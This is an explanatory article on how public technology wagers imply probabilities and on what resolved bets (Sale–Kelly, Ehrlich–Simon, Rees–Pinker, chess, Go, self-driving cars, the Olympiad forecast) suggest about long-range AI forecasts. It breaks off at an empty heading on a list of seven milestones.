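# Resolved public technology wagers and what they show about long-range AI risk forecasts

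## How a public bet becomes a probability

A public technology wager is a bet between named people, on published terms and with a deadline, about how a technology will develop or what it will do to society. In some of these wagers, one side bets that a technology, or the growth that comes with it, will end in disaster. Others are about when a machine will match a particular human skill. Newer ones are about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy or even end humanity. Enough of these bets have come due to form a small historical record. Most long-range predictions about AI cannot yet be tested directly, so the results of similar earlier predictions are the closest available check on them.

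Many wagers start as an argument on a blog or social media and stay there, but others go into a registry. The Long Now Foundation, a US non-profit, launched one such registry, Long Bets, in 2002, and WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) printed the first entries. The hope was that a public list of terms and results would show which kinds of truths are easiest to forecast and which kinds of people are most reliably right.

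### The parts of a wager

In March 2025, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $250 that AI would be able to write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2030, and Litt agreed to pay $750 if it happened, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. These amounts are the stakes, or what each person loses if he is wrong. The odds are the ratio between the stakes. Litt gave "3:1 odds", according to a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), so he risked three dollars for every dollar Besiroglu risked.

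A bet also needs a deadline, because someone who says that a machine will "eventually" do something can never lose. It needs a judge (in this case Litt) and resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins. Settlement is the payment, which normally follows the event or the deadline. Sometimes a bettor who is almost certain they will lose pays sooner, which is called an early concession.

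Long Bets has a stricter procedure. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires both sides to pay in at least $200 when the bet begins and to each publish an argument for their view. The bet must run for at least two years. If the bettors don't agree on who won, the foundation decides, and the money goes to a charity the winner has named. Private bettors have to arrange all of this themselves. They can trust each other or put the stakes in a joint account, but the blog post *Long Term Bets* points out that a joint account ties up the money and only partly protects against a partner who cheats or disappears.

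### The break-even probability

Stakes translate into a probability through a short calculation. Suppose that a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and that the event has probability *p*. The bettor gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain is:

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

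*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Besiroglu risked $250 to win $750, so the break-even probability was 250/1,000, or 25%. If the true chance of the event was 40%, the bet was worth 0.4 × $750 − 0.6 × $250 = $150 to Besiroglu on average. If the true chance was 10%, Besiroglu lost $150 on average. Litt risked $750 to win $250, so Litt's break-even probability that the event would *not* happen was 75%, which is equivalent to a 25% chance that it would.

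The formula works for any pair of stakes, and even odds always give 50%. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one. The break-even probability of a crash is therefore 5,000/30,000, or 16.67%, which is the figure the bettors published.

### What an accepted bet reveals

If both bettors want to make money on average, the break-even probability is a lower bound on one bettor's estimate and an upper bound on the other's. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interviewer told Litt that 3-to-1 odds amounted to "a 25% chance", but the bet implied only that Besiroglu thought the event at least 25% likely and Litt thought it at most 25% likely. Besiroglu's estimate could have been 30% or 95%, and Litt's could have been 20% or close to zero. Litt replied that 25% was still about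 right, or perhaps a little low, but readers could not have inferred that from the stakes alone.

*If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* shows that the probability implied by a bet can match neither bettor's belief. Alice gives an event a 20% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Alice stakes $100 against it and Bob stakes $42.86 on it. Each expects to gain $14.29 by their own estimate, and the break-even probability is 30%. Both would also have accepted any other odds implying a probability between 20% and 40%, so the exact figure within that range depends on bargaining.

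The odds a person offers can imply a much lower probability than the one they believe. In *I'm sure that a Democrat will win in 2008*, published on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why people who profess near certainty so often insist on even odds. He wrote that someone who is 99% sure might not want to offer 100 to 1, but could well offer 5 to 1 if nothing less would attract an opponent. An observer who saw only the 5-to-1 bet would learn that this person thought the probability was at least 83%.

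A Long Bets entry provides even less information, because the site allows only even odds. It shows only which side of 50% each bettor was on. Even odds also prevent some disagreements from becoming bets. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* points out that a person who is certain of an event cannot bet against someone who thinks it 60% likely, because both would want the same side. All of these bounds also assume that the bettors care only about expected money, which is often untrue.

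One way to get an exact probability from a bettor is to ask them to accept either side of the bet at the same odds. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed this in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), after the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a critic a bet and the public editor of *The New York Times* objected that it would make Silver look partisan. Silver's model then implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Barack Obama's re-election, or a probability of 75% to 80%. Tabarrok argued that if Silver believed the model, he should have been willing to take either side at those odds and let a coin toss decide which one he got. A forecaster who accepts those terms has a stake in the accuracy of the odds but not in the outcome.

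### The case for betting in public

Anyone can make a claim for free, but Tabarrok argues that a bet costs people who don't know what they are talking about more on average than people who do, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. In *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok adds that the prospect of a bet makes people think more carefully before they speak. Caplan, on Econlib (2013), calls bets a very good way of finding out what people really think and who is right. Caplan's "Bettor's Oath", which the forecasting platform Metaculus quotes in part, commits its followers to bet on their words, refine them, or recant when someone challenges them. Refining may be the most useful of these. A vague warning needs a date and a test before anyone can bet on it, and when people try to add them, they sometimes discover that they did not disagree or had not meant anything very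 definite.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that a duty to bet would work as a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* Caplan partly agrees. He accepts that the norm burdens people who are only thinking out loud, but holds that the burden falls on those who then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Cowen also suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan replies that a portfolio covers a narrow range of questions, all bundled together. Whether betting improves what people say in public is an empirical question, as Tabarrok accepts, and this exchange does not settle it.

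### Calibration and the Brier score

The outcome of a single bet or forecast can rarely show whether the probability was right. Events with a 25% chance happen one time in four, so a forecaster who said 25% may have been correct even if the event happens. Suppose one person said 25% and another said 50%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the second person, but only by a factor of two. If it does not happen, the evidence favours the first person by a factor of 1.5, because they gave that outcome a 75% chance and the second person gave it 50%. A single result can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

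A series of forecasts is more informative than a single one. If twenty unrelated events each have a 25% chance, about five should happen, and ten or more would happen less than 2% of the time. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance come true.

Caplan (Econlib, 2020) compares one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, and a long betting record to a tennis ranking. By then, Caplan had won all 20 bets that had come due. Such a streak is stronger evidence of skill if each bet was hard to win. With a 50% chance of winning each bet, 20 straight wins would happen about one time in a million, but with a 90% chance they would happen about 12% of the time.

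The Brier score grades a set of forecasts with one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for meteorologists, who had argued for more than half a century about how to tell a good weather forecast from a bad one. In its usual modern form, the score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Here is an invented forecaster with five forecasts:

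| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | 0.0100 |
| 70% | happened (1) | 0.0900 |
| 40% | did not happen (0) | 0.1600 |
| 25% | happened (1) | 0.5625 |
| 10% | did not happen (0) | 0.0100 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.8325, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of about 0.167. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. More than two thirds of this forecaster's total comes from the one event that happened after being given a 25% chance. If that event had not happened, the score would have been about 0.067, so with only five forecasts a single surprise can more than double the score.

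Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. The score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which calibration doesn't measure. If 30% of some class of events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A forecaster who gives 100% to the events that happen and 0% to the rest is equally well calibrated but scores 0.

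### Wagers, markets, tournaments and scored predictions

A wager between two people yields one number, fixed on the day they agree to it, while a prediction market yields a number that changes as people trade. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price works as a break-even probability. Someone who pays 63 cents for a share that pays a dollar is risking 63 cents to win 37, which breaks even if the event has a 63% chance of happening. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, opened such a market on Manifold, a site that uses play money, about the same question as the bet with Litt. At one point it stood at 63%, far above the 25% of the original wager. The two figures are compatible because the wager marked a point between two people's estimates in March 2025, while the market price reflects many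 traders and whatever they had learned since.

Participants in a forecasting tournament don't need to find an opponent. They state probabilities on a shared list of questions, and the organisers score them, often with the Brier score or a related rule. Generalists with a proven record of accuracy in such contests, usually on short-range questions, are called superforecasters. Forecasting platforms can also ask for a range of dates instead of a yes or no. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* asked about authorship in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. With 29 forecasters, the median answer was May 2030, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from July 2025 to February 2037. A bet with a single deadline would not have shown this range of more than eleven years.

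The oldest forecasts usually have neither stakes nor probabilities, so later readers have to score them as best they can. In 2017, *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* scored predictions on the Long Bets site that had expired without finding a challenger, and found more than three times as many false as true. People who publish a prediction without a probability presumably think it more likely than not, so at least half should have come true, and the result suggests strong overconfidence. However, the tally was made by one reader and left out the hardest cases, and the predictors had risked no more than a $50 fee.

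### Claims about timing, effects and catastrophe

There are several kinds of long-range claims about AI, and a bet on one kind may provide little evidence about another. Capability claims predict that an AI system will perform some task, or reach some test score, by a given date. Effects claims predict how much will change as a result, for example in economic growth. Catastrophe claims predict that the outcome will be ruinous, up to and including human extinction. The last two are severity claims, because they concern how much harm or upheaval a technology will cause, not when it will arrive.

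People often argue about severity but bet on milestones, because milestones are easier to judge. Besiroglu and a co-author did this in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a response to a post warning that AI was close to extremely dangerous levels of capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) The pair offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of a list of events would occur by the start of 2026. The result could show whether AI was advancing as fast as the post claimed, but not how dangerous the advance was.

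Two people can disagree about whether a very powerful system will arrive by some date and still agree about the overall risk of catastrophe. Someone who gives 80% to its arrival, and 5% to catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 4%. So does someone who gives 20% to its arrival and 20% to catastrophe if it arrives. These two could bet against each other on the system's arrival. Two people who both give 80% to its arrival, but put the chance of catastrophe afterward at 1% and 50%, would have no reason to bet against each other on its arrival.

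A bettor can therefore lose because of an error in timing, severity or wording. In a timing error, the event happens earlier or later than the bettor expected. In a severity error, the technology does more or less harm, or changes more or less, than the bettor predicted. In a wording error, the written criteria don't match the claim the two sides were arguing about. The Metaculus question about the *Annals of Mathematics* could have this problem, because a program could write an excellent paper on its own and the journal could still decline to list a program as an author.

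## Wagers that technology or growth would bring disaster

All three kinds of error appear in a $1,000 bet that ran from 1995 to 2020 on whether civilisation would collapse. Kirkpatrick Sale, an American writer, had just published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. The book ended by predicting that industrial civilisation would crumble "within not more than a few decades". Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of the technology magazine WIRED, disagreed strongly and went to interview Sale with a cheque in his pocket.

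### Sale against Kelly

Kelly asked Sale when the collapse would come, which Sale had never thought about. In CounterPunch's *2020*, Sale recalls blurting out "2020" because the number had a "nice familiar ophthalmological ring" and seemed far away.

Kelly also asked how anyone could tell, and Sale improvised three measures, which Elon University has preserved in a database of predictions. The first was an economic collapse that would make the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless and cause a dislocation many times worse than in 1930. The second was a revolt of the poor against the rich, both within rich societies and between nations. The third was environmental disaster, in which the ozone hole would make Australia unlivable and new diseases uncovered by deforestation would do the same to most of Africa. Asked how certain he was, Sale said he had suggested to his daughters that having children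 would be a mistake.

Kelly then put all this into one sentence, betting that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", which he listed as a worldwide collapse of currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and environmental disasters "of some significant size". The stakes were even, and Sale wrote a cheque although he had little more than $1,000 in the bank. William Patrick, a book editor who had worked with both men, held the money.

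As the deadline approached, the result looked less obvious than Kelly had expected, and the two men asked Patrick to decide. Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, printed the full ruling, which Patrick sent on 31 December 2020. Patrick scored the disasters like rounds in a boxing match:

- **Environment:** Sale won this round. After a year of fires, floods, record warmth and the worst hurricane season yet, Patrick found it hard to dispute that the world was at least "close to" a global environmental disaster.
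- **Economy:** Kelly won easily. Even in a pandemic, unemployment was nowhere near a crisis, the main currencies were steady and the Dow Jones share index had recently reached 30,000.
- **War between rich and poor:** Patrick called this a toss-up with an edge to Sale. China and India had grown much richer, but he also counted terrorism, the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and riots in the US and Europe.

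Sale was therefore slightly ahead on rounds, but he lost because of the bet's wording. Patrick decided to follow it closely, and thought two phrases mattered most. "Not even close" helped Sale, because a near miss would be enough to prove Kelly wrong. "Convergence" helped Kelly, because it meant that all three disasters had to happen together, and there was no sign of the economic one. Patrick gave Kelly the win but called it "a squeaker".

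Kelly had argued for a much clearer victory. He admitted that "close" was a poor and completely arbitrary word for a bet, but he also returned to the measures Sale had named in 1995. The dollar and the yen still had value, and millions of people were living in Australia. He conceded that the environmental prediction was half true and thought COVID-19 was the best evidence for it. Sale's original forecast failed badly on all three counts. The bet was close only because Kelly's summary had replaced an unlivable continent with disasters "of some significant size".

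"I cannot accept that I lost," Sale wrote in a WIRED passage reproduced in Slashdot's *A 25-Year-Old Bet Comes Due*. He argued that the trajectory of disasters had brought the world much closer to his prediction. Rad Geek's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021) quotes Kelly's reply that this had been a gentleman's bet and Sale was a cad. Sale's position is hard to reconcile with his own CounterPunch article, written about a year before the deadline, in which he conceded that the collapse had not come yet. Kelly offered to go double or nothing on the next 25 years, but Sale declined.

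### Ehrlich, Simon and the price of metals

Fifteen years before Sale and Kelly's bet, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made one that could be settled by prices, without a judge. Ehrlich was famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968) and expected population growth to run up against the limits of the Earth's resources. Simon expected people to invent their way around shortages. If Ehrlich was right, raw materials would become more expensive, so Simon invited him to pick any materials and any date more than a year away. In September 1980 Ehrlich picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years.

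The bet covered $1,000 worth of the metals at 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five became cheaper. Blackman's *Wanna bet on that hypothesis?* reports that Ehrlich paid roughly $570, so the metals had lost about 57% of their value. Because the payment depended on the size of the price change, it shows how wrong Ehrlich was, which a fixed stake would not have shown.

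Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, treat Simon's bet with Ehrlich as a short sale, a trade that makes money when a price falls. Seen this way, Simon had the riskier side. He could win at most $1,000, even if the metals became free, but his possible losses had no limit if they became scarce. Econlib's *a longer term simon ehrlich bet* notes that Simon always admitted he might lose.

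Simon might well have lost in another decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, priced the same bundle from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the possible ten-year bets, and by a wide margin. The investor Paul Kedrosky ran a similar test, which Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) quotes. Simon won in eight of the ten start years in the 1980s but only four in the 1990s.

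These re-runs are less conclusive than they look, because the ten-year periods overlap. A bet that starts in 1984 shares nine years of prices with one that starts in 1985, and the period from 1900 to 2007 contains only about ten separate decades. The re-runs still show that Simon's win in 1990 was weak evidence for his general theory, but they don't vindicate Ehrlich's theory either. Metal prices were only a proxy for what the two men were arguing about, and they could rise in a typical decade without the disaster that Ehrlich feared. The world's population roughly quadrupled over the same century, and most people became much richer.

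### The second bet that never happened

In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon new bets on 15 trends over the following decade, and Simon refused them all. The trends included firewood and fertile cropland per person, ocean fish catches, AIDS deaths, and the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon said he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. He compared the offer to a dispute about the Olympics in which he predicted better athletic performances and his opponents would bet only on the weather or the condition of the track. Another objection went back to 1980, when he had insisted on materials without heavy government controls because his theory was about what people do in free markets. He also believed that many environmental problems get worse while a country is developing and improve as it becomes rich, so a ten-year trend could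 be the opposite of the long-term one.

In *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, Caplan discusses a 2021 study in which Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak worked out how the bets would have ended. In 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data, the score becomes nine to three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted but then fell steeply.

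Simon would have won on nearly all the measures he preferred. Life expectancy at birth was 66.1 years in 1994, 68.7 years in 2004 and 72.6 years by 2018. People had more calories to eat, and fish consumption per person rose if farmed fish are included. The one exception was skin cancer, which became slightly more common.

So each side would have won on its own list. Caplan objects that several of the 15 trends are what anyone would expect if progress continued, since rich people burn hardly any firewood. This seems right, and none of the 15 was the kind of disaster described in *The Population Bomb*. A defender of Ehrlich could answer that shrinking cropland and emptier oceans are early signs, and that the harm to people comes later. That may be true, but testing it would have required a later deadline and a measure of the harm. The quarrel has continued since Ehrlich's death. In *Paul Ehrlich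 was wrong about everything*, published in December 2026, Demsas attacked a scientific journal for posthumously calling him a visionary.

### Tierney, Simmons and $200 oil

Ehrlich lost because prices fell, but the energy investor Matthew Simmons lost a similar bet even though the price of oil rose. In August 2005 *The New York Times Magazine* ran a cover article about a coming oil shortage that included predictions of soaring prices. The journalist John Tierney, an admirer of Simon, responded by betting Simmons $5,000 that oil would average less than $200 a barrel in 2010. Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* reported the settlement.

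Oil cost about $65 a barrel at the time of the bet and averaged a little under $80 in 2010, well short of the $200 Simmons needed, so Tierney won. An earlier deadline would not have changed the result. Oil briefly rose above $140 in July 2008, but even that peak was far below $200, and the bet was on a yearly average.

### Rees, Pinker and the origin of COVID-19

A catastrophe of the size predicted in the bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker happened before the deadline, but the two men still could not say who had won.

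Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had been writing about the dangers of biotechnology since 2002. On the Long Bets site he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment. Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the other side in 2017. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) gives the stakes as $400.

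Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that no government could police them all. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those who do have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought the public takes pessimists too seriously, and the odds are against any extreme and specific event that has never happened.

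Then COVID-19 killed far more than a million people. The terms excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. As the two men explain in their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), they agreed at once that the evidence was not good enough and put off the decision. They warned that the bet might never be settled.

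In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) says in *Betting men* that they took this test from Metaculus to resolve a bet that was "too-vague-to-settle". Shortly before the deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, went through the eleven agencies and concluded that none was likely to say anything. The list included the Chinese agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

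By then both of them leaned towards a laboratory leak, the explanation that would have made Rees right. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory. Pinker was still uncertain but put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and wrote that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

The evidence since the deadline points both ways. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency concluded, with low confidence, that the virus most likely came from a laboratory (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The CIA is not a public health agency, so its view would not have counted even if it had come a month earlier. In June 2025 an expert panel of the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested spillover from animals, but WHO (2025) stressed that China had not shared important data and that every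 hypothesis was still open. In 2026, 23 of the panel's 27 original members repeated their position in *Nature*, in a statement excerpted in *COVID's origins* (University of Nebraska Medical Center). *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to the pandemic, told CNN in August 2026 that he now thought a laboratory leak was the most likely explanation.

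### Direction, size or date

The pessimist lost all four bets, but not through the same mistake.

| Bet | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale against Kelly | Right on the environment, wrong on the economy | Much too large | Unknown, as Sale still expected a collapse |
| Ehrlich against Simon | Wrong | Expected a rise, but prices fell 57% | Many other start years would have won |
| Simmons against Tierney | Right | Needed about nine times the actual rise | No year up to 2010 would have won |
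| Rees against Pinker | Not part of the bet | Right, if the virus came from a laboratory | Right, on the same condition |

The most common error was to see a real trend but greatly overestimate how far it would go by the deadline, as Sale and Simmons each did. Only Ehrlich clearly got the direction wrong, and that result depended on which decade the bet covered. Rees, unlike the others, may have been right about everything and lost because health agencies kept quiet.

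Sale's main defence was that things had become worse, and he had some evidence. He pointed out in 2019 that the ten hottest years on record had all come since 2005, and he counted 65 countries at war. Patrick accepted part of this. But a worsening trend supports only the direction of Sale's forecast, and he had bet on how bad things would be in a particular year.

Sale could also say that only his date was wrong. He came to describe the collapse as a "slow avalanche" that would bury the village in the end. Nobody can rule this out, because a late disaster looks the same as one that will never come. The usual way to tell them apart is to set another deadline. Kelly offered one, but Sale turned it down, so his forecast has no date by which it could fail.

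Some Slashdot readers also defended the pessimists by arguing that many predicted disasters were avoided because people listened to the warnings. They gave the example of air that became cleaner after the US created its Environmental Protection Agency. This is a good defence of warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, but it does little to defend Sale, who made no such condition and thought industrial civilisation could not save itself. Kelly explained the result by saying that Sale had judged the problems fairly well but underestimated people's ability to deal with them, as they had by rapidly developing COVID-19 vaccines.

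The record is much weaker evidence against people who think a disaster is unlikely but possible. Suppose an optimist gives a disaster a 1% chance and it does not happen. The optimist's forecast fits that result about ten times better than a forecast of 90% (99% against 10%). But it fits only 1.1 times better than a forecast of 10% (99% against 90%), which is almost no evidence. Long Bets once ran a bet on whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. The Earth's survival is strong evidence against anyone who was sure that it would, but very weak evidence against anyone who worried about a small risk.

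People with that kind of worry rarely appear in the record, because even odds are a bad deal for them. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance and stakes $200 on it at even odds expects to lose $160. Sale and Simmons both bet at even odds, so if they were betting to win, both thought their disaster more likely than not. Rees may not have been betting to win. He said he fervently hoped to lose, and his argument with Pinker was mostly about rare events. He compared the risk to financial markets, where one sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains.

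## Wagers on when AI would reach a milestone

The pessimists lost every disaster bet, but bets about when a machine will match a human skill have had mixed results. AI optimists lost the best-known ones they made before 2020, because machines took longer than they expected. Since 2021, most of the losers have been people who expected progress to be slower than it was.

### Chess, 1968 to 1978

In August 1968, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a game during an AI conference at Edinburgh University. McCarthy said that within ten years a computer program would be strong enough to beat Levy. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, recount that Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet.

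Levy was earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess Part 5*, so he risked more than half his annual income at even odds. In each of three challenge matches, he won the first game and the programmers gave up the second. He won the bet in the last match, in Toronto in 1978, by beating CHESS 4.7, a program running on a mainframe computer.

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* dates the first computer victories over some of the top human players to the late 1980s. Levy was an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, so a program that could beat him may have existed a little earlier. McCarthy and Michie correctly predicted that a computer would reach this level, but their ten-year forecast was too early by up to ten years.

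### Go, 1997 to 2010

In 1997, the software developer Darren Cook asked people who wrote programs for the board game Go when a program would reach 1-dan, the level of a strong amateur. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher ranked one level below 1-dan, wondered whether the answers would be so optimistic if people had to bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

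For nine years Tromp looked very likely to win his bet. Computers became much faster, but according to computer-go.info this hardly helped, because the best Go programs could not make good use of the extra speed. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári published a method that chooses moves by playing out large numbers of partly random games. Programs that used it became stronger on faster machines. By 2010 a program called Zen had reached 3-dan on a popular Go server, although Tromp had also improved, to a strong 2-dan on the European scale.

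Zen's author did not enter it in the match, so Cook used another program, Many Faces of Go, which Tromp beat 4–0 in December 2010. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Zen beat Tromp 3–1 when they repeated the challenge in January 2012. Cook lost a 13-year bet by about a year, and he might have won it if Zen had been available. Anyone who had extrapolated from the programs of 2005 would have expected him to miss by much more.

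### Self-driving cars, 2010 to 2026

In November 2010, the writer Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Lee (2010) bet $500 against this in *A Bet*. For Avent to win, someone without a driving licence had to be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, fall asleep, and wake up in Philadelphia three or four hours later. The car had to be commercially available, either to buy or as a taxi, with nobody guiding it from inside or remotely.

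Lee expected the step from a research prototype to a safe product to take longer than people thought. He also expected manufacturers to worry about lawsuits, and regulators to be even more cautious. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical problems or the legal ones. But he expected them to be solved one after the other, because politicians would not start a serious debate until prototypes were about as safe as human drivers.

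Avent's daughter must have turned 16 by early November 2026. Neither man seems to have announced a result, but Lee has very probably won because the terms required a long journey. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, was serving the public in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026), but its service did not cover the whole of those cities or the motorways between them. Lee's broader forecast was too pessimistic. He had doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s, but people were riding in driverless taxis in Phoenix by 2022.

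The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano lost a series of bets on self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made similar bets about a dozen times, because everyone he met disagreed with him. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he explains that he put the probability at 60%, so he expected to make only $20 for every $100 he staked. He wanted to test the principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology cannot do yet.

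Only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. Christiano wrote that with the same evidence but more experience, he would have said 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had told him that even 50% was crazy. He concluded that experts often know about obstacles they can't easily explain, and that "pretty good" is far from "actually good enough". But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the result depended on so many things that could have gone differently, including the pandemic.

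One event decided nearly all of the dozen lost bets, so together they are little more evidence of poor judgement than a single lost bet would be. Christiano also corrected himself well. When he conceded, he estimated that the ten cities would take another two and a half years, or until about January 2026. In February 2026, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced four new cities, which brought Waymo's total to ten metropolitan areas. The original deadline was therefore about two years and seven months too early, if areas where Waymo was still inviting its first riders count.

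One larger bet on self-driving cars is still open. In Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer John Carmack bet another programmer, Jeff Atwood, $10,000 for charity that people in major cities will be able to use cars that drive themselves under all conditions by 1 January 2030.

### One bit of evidence from the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano was too optimistic about cars, but he underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In November 2021, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and they wanted a near-term prediction on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI system would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under contest conditions, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students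 try to solve six very hard problems.

Christiano said 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. They staked no money, but Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each of them should get. He used a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other person gave to it. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

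By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply their odds by this ratio. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, raising their confidence that he had the better picture of AI progress from 50% to 67%. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 9 to 1 would still favour him, but by 9 to 2, or 82%.

Evidence of this kind is often measured in bits, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each bit doubles the odds. A ratio of two is one bit, a ratio of four is two bits and a ratio of eight is three. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain much less:

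0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, or about 0.13 bits

Without a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have lost roughly an eighth of a bit, so it would take seven or eight such failures to cancel out his gain from one gold medal. The difference is fair because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano suggested that if Yudkowsky wanted more credit for a gold medal, he should state a higher probability beforehand. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold medal but lost 0.44 bits without one.

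Christiano proposed giving Yudkowsky's opinion twice the weight of his own if an AI won a gold medal, and giving his own 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's if none did. A reader objected that this was far too much, given how little effort either of them had put into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the proposal to a footnote. He also said he would change his view less if an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. A silver or bronze medal would not change his view, because he gave one of those about a 20% chance.

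In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Traders on Manifold raised their probability to 93% that this result would count, and Christiano later confirmed that it did. The model did not solve the last problem, which was the hardest that year.

Christiano had partly anticipated this. He was most confident that the hardest problems would defeat an AI, and had given it only a 4% chance of solving one. A gold medal was a noisier test, because students sometimes earn one with four or five problems, and an AI would have four chances at getting a set that suited it. He had already raised his estimate for gold after looking up the medal thresholds. Even the winner of this exchange had given an AI only a 16% chance of gold.

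The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's loss on self-driving cars. Someone who had said 30% would have given a 70% chance to what happened, while Christiano gave it 40%. The ratio is 1.75, or about 0.8 bits. His two mistakes were in opposite directions and about equally informative.

### The list of seven milestones, 2022 to 2023

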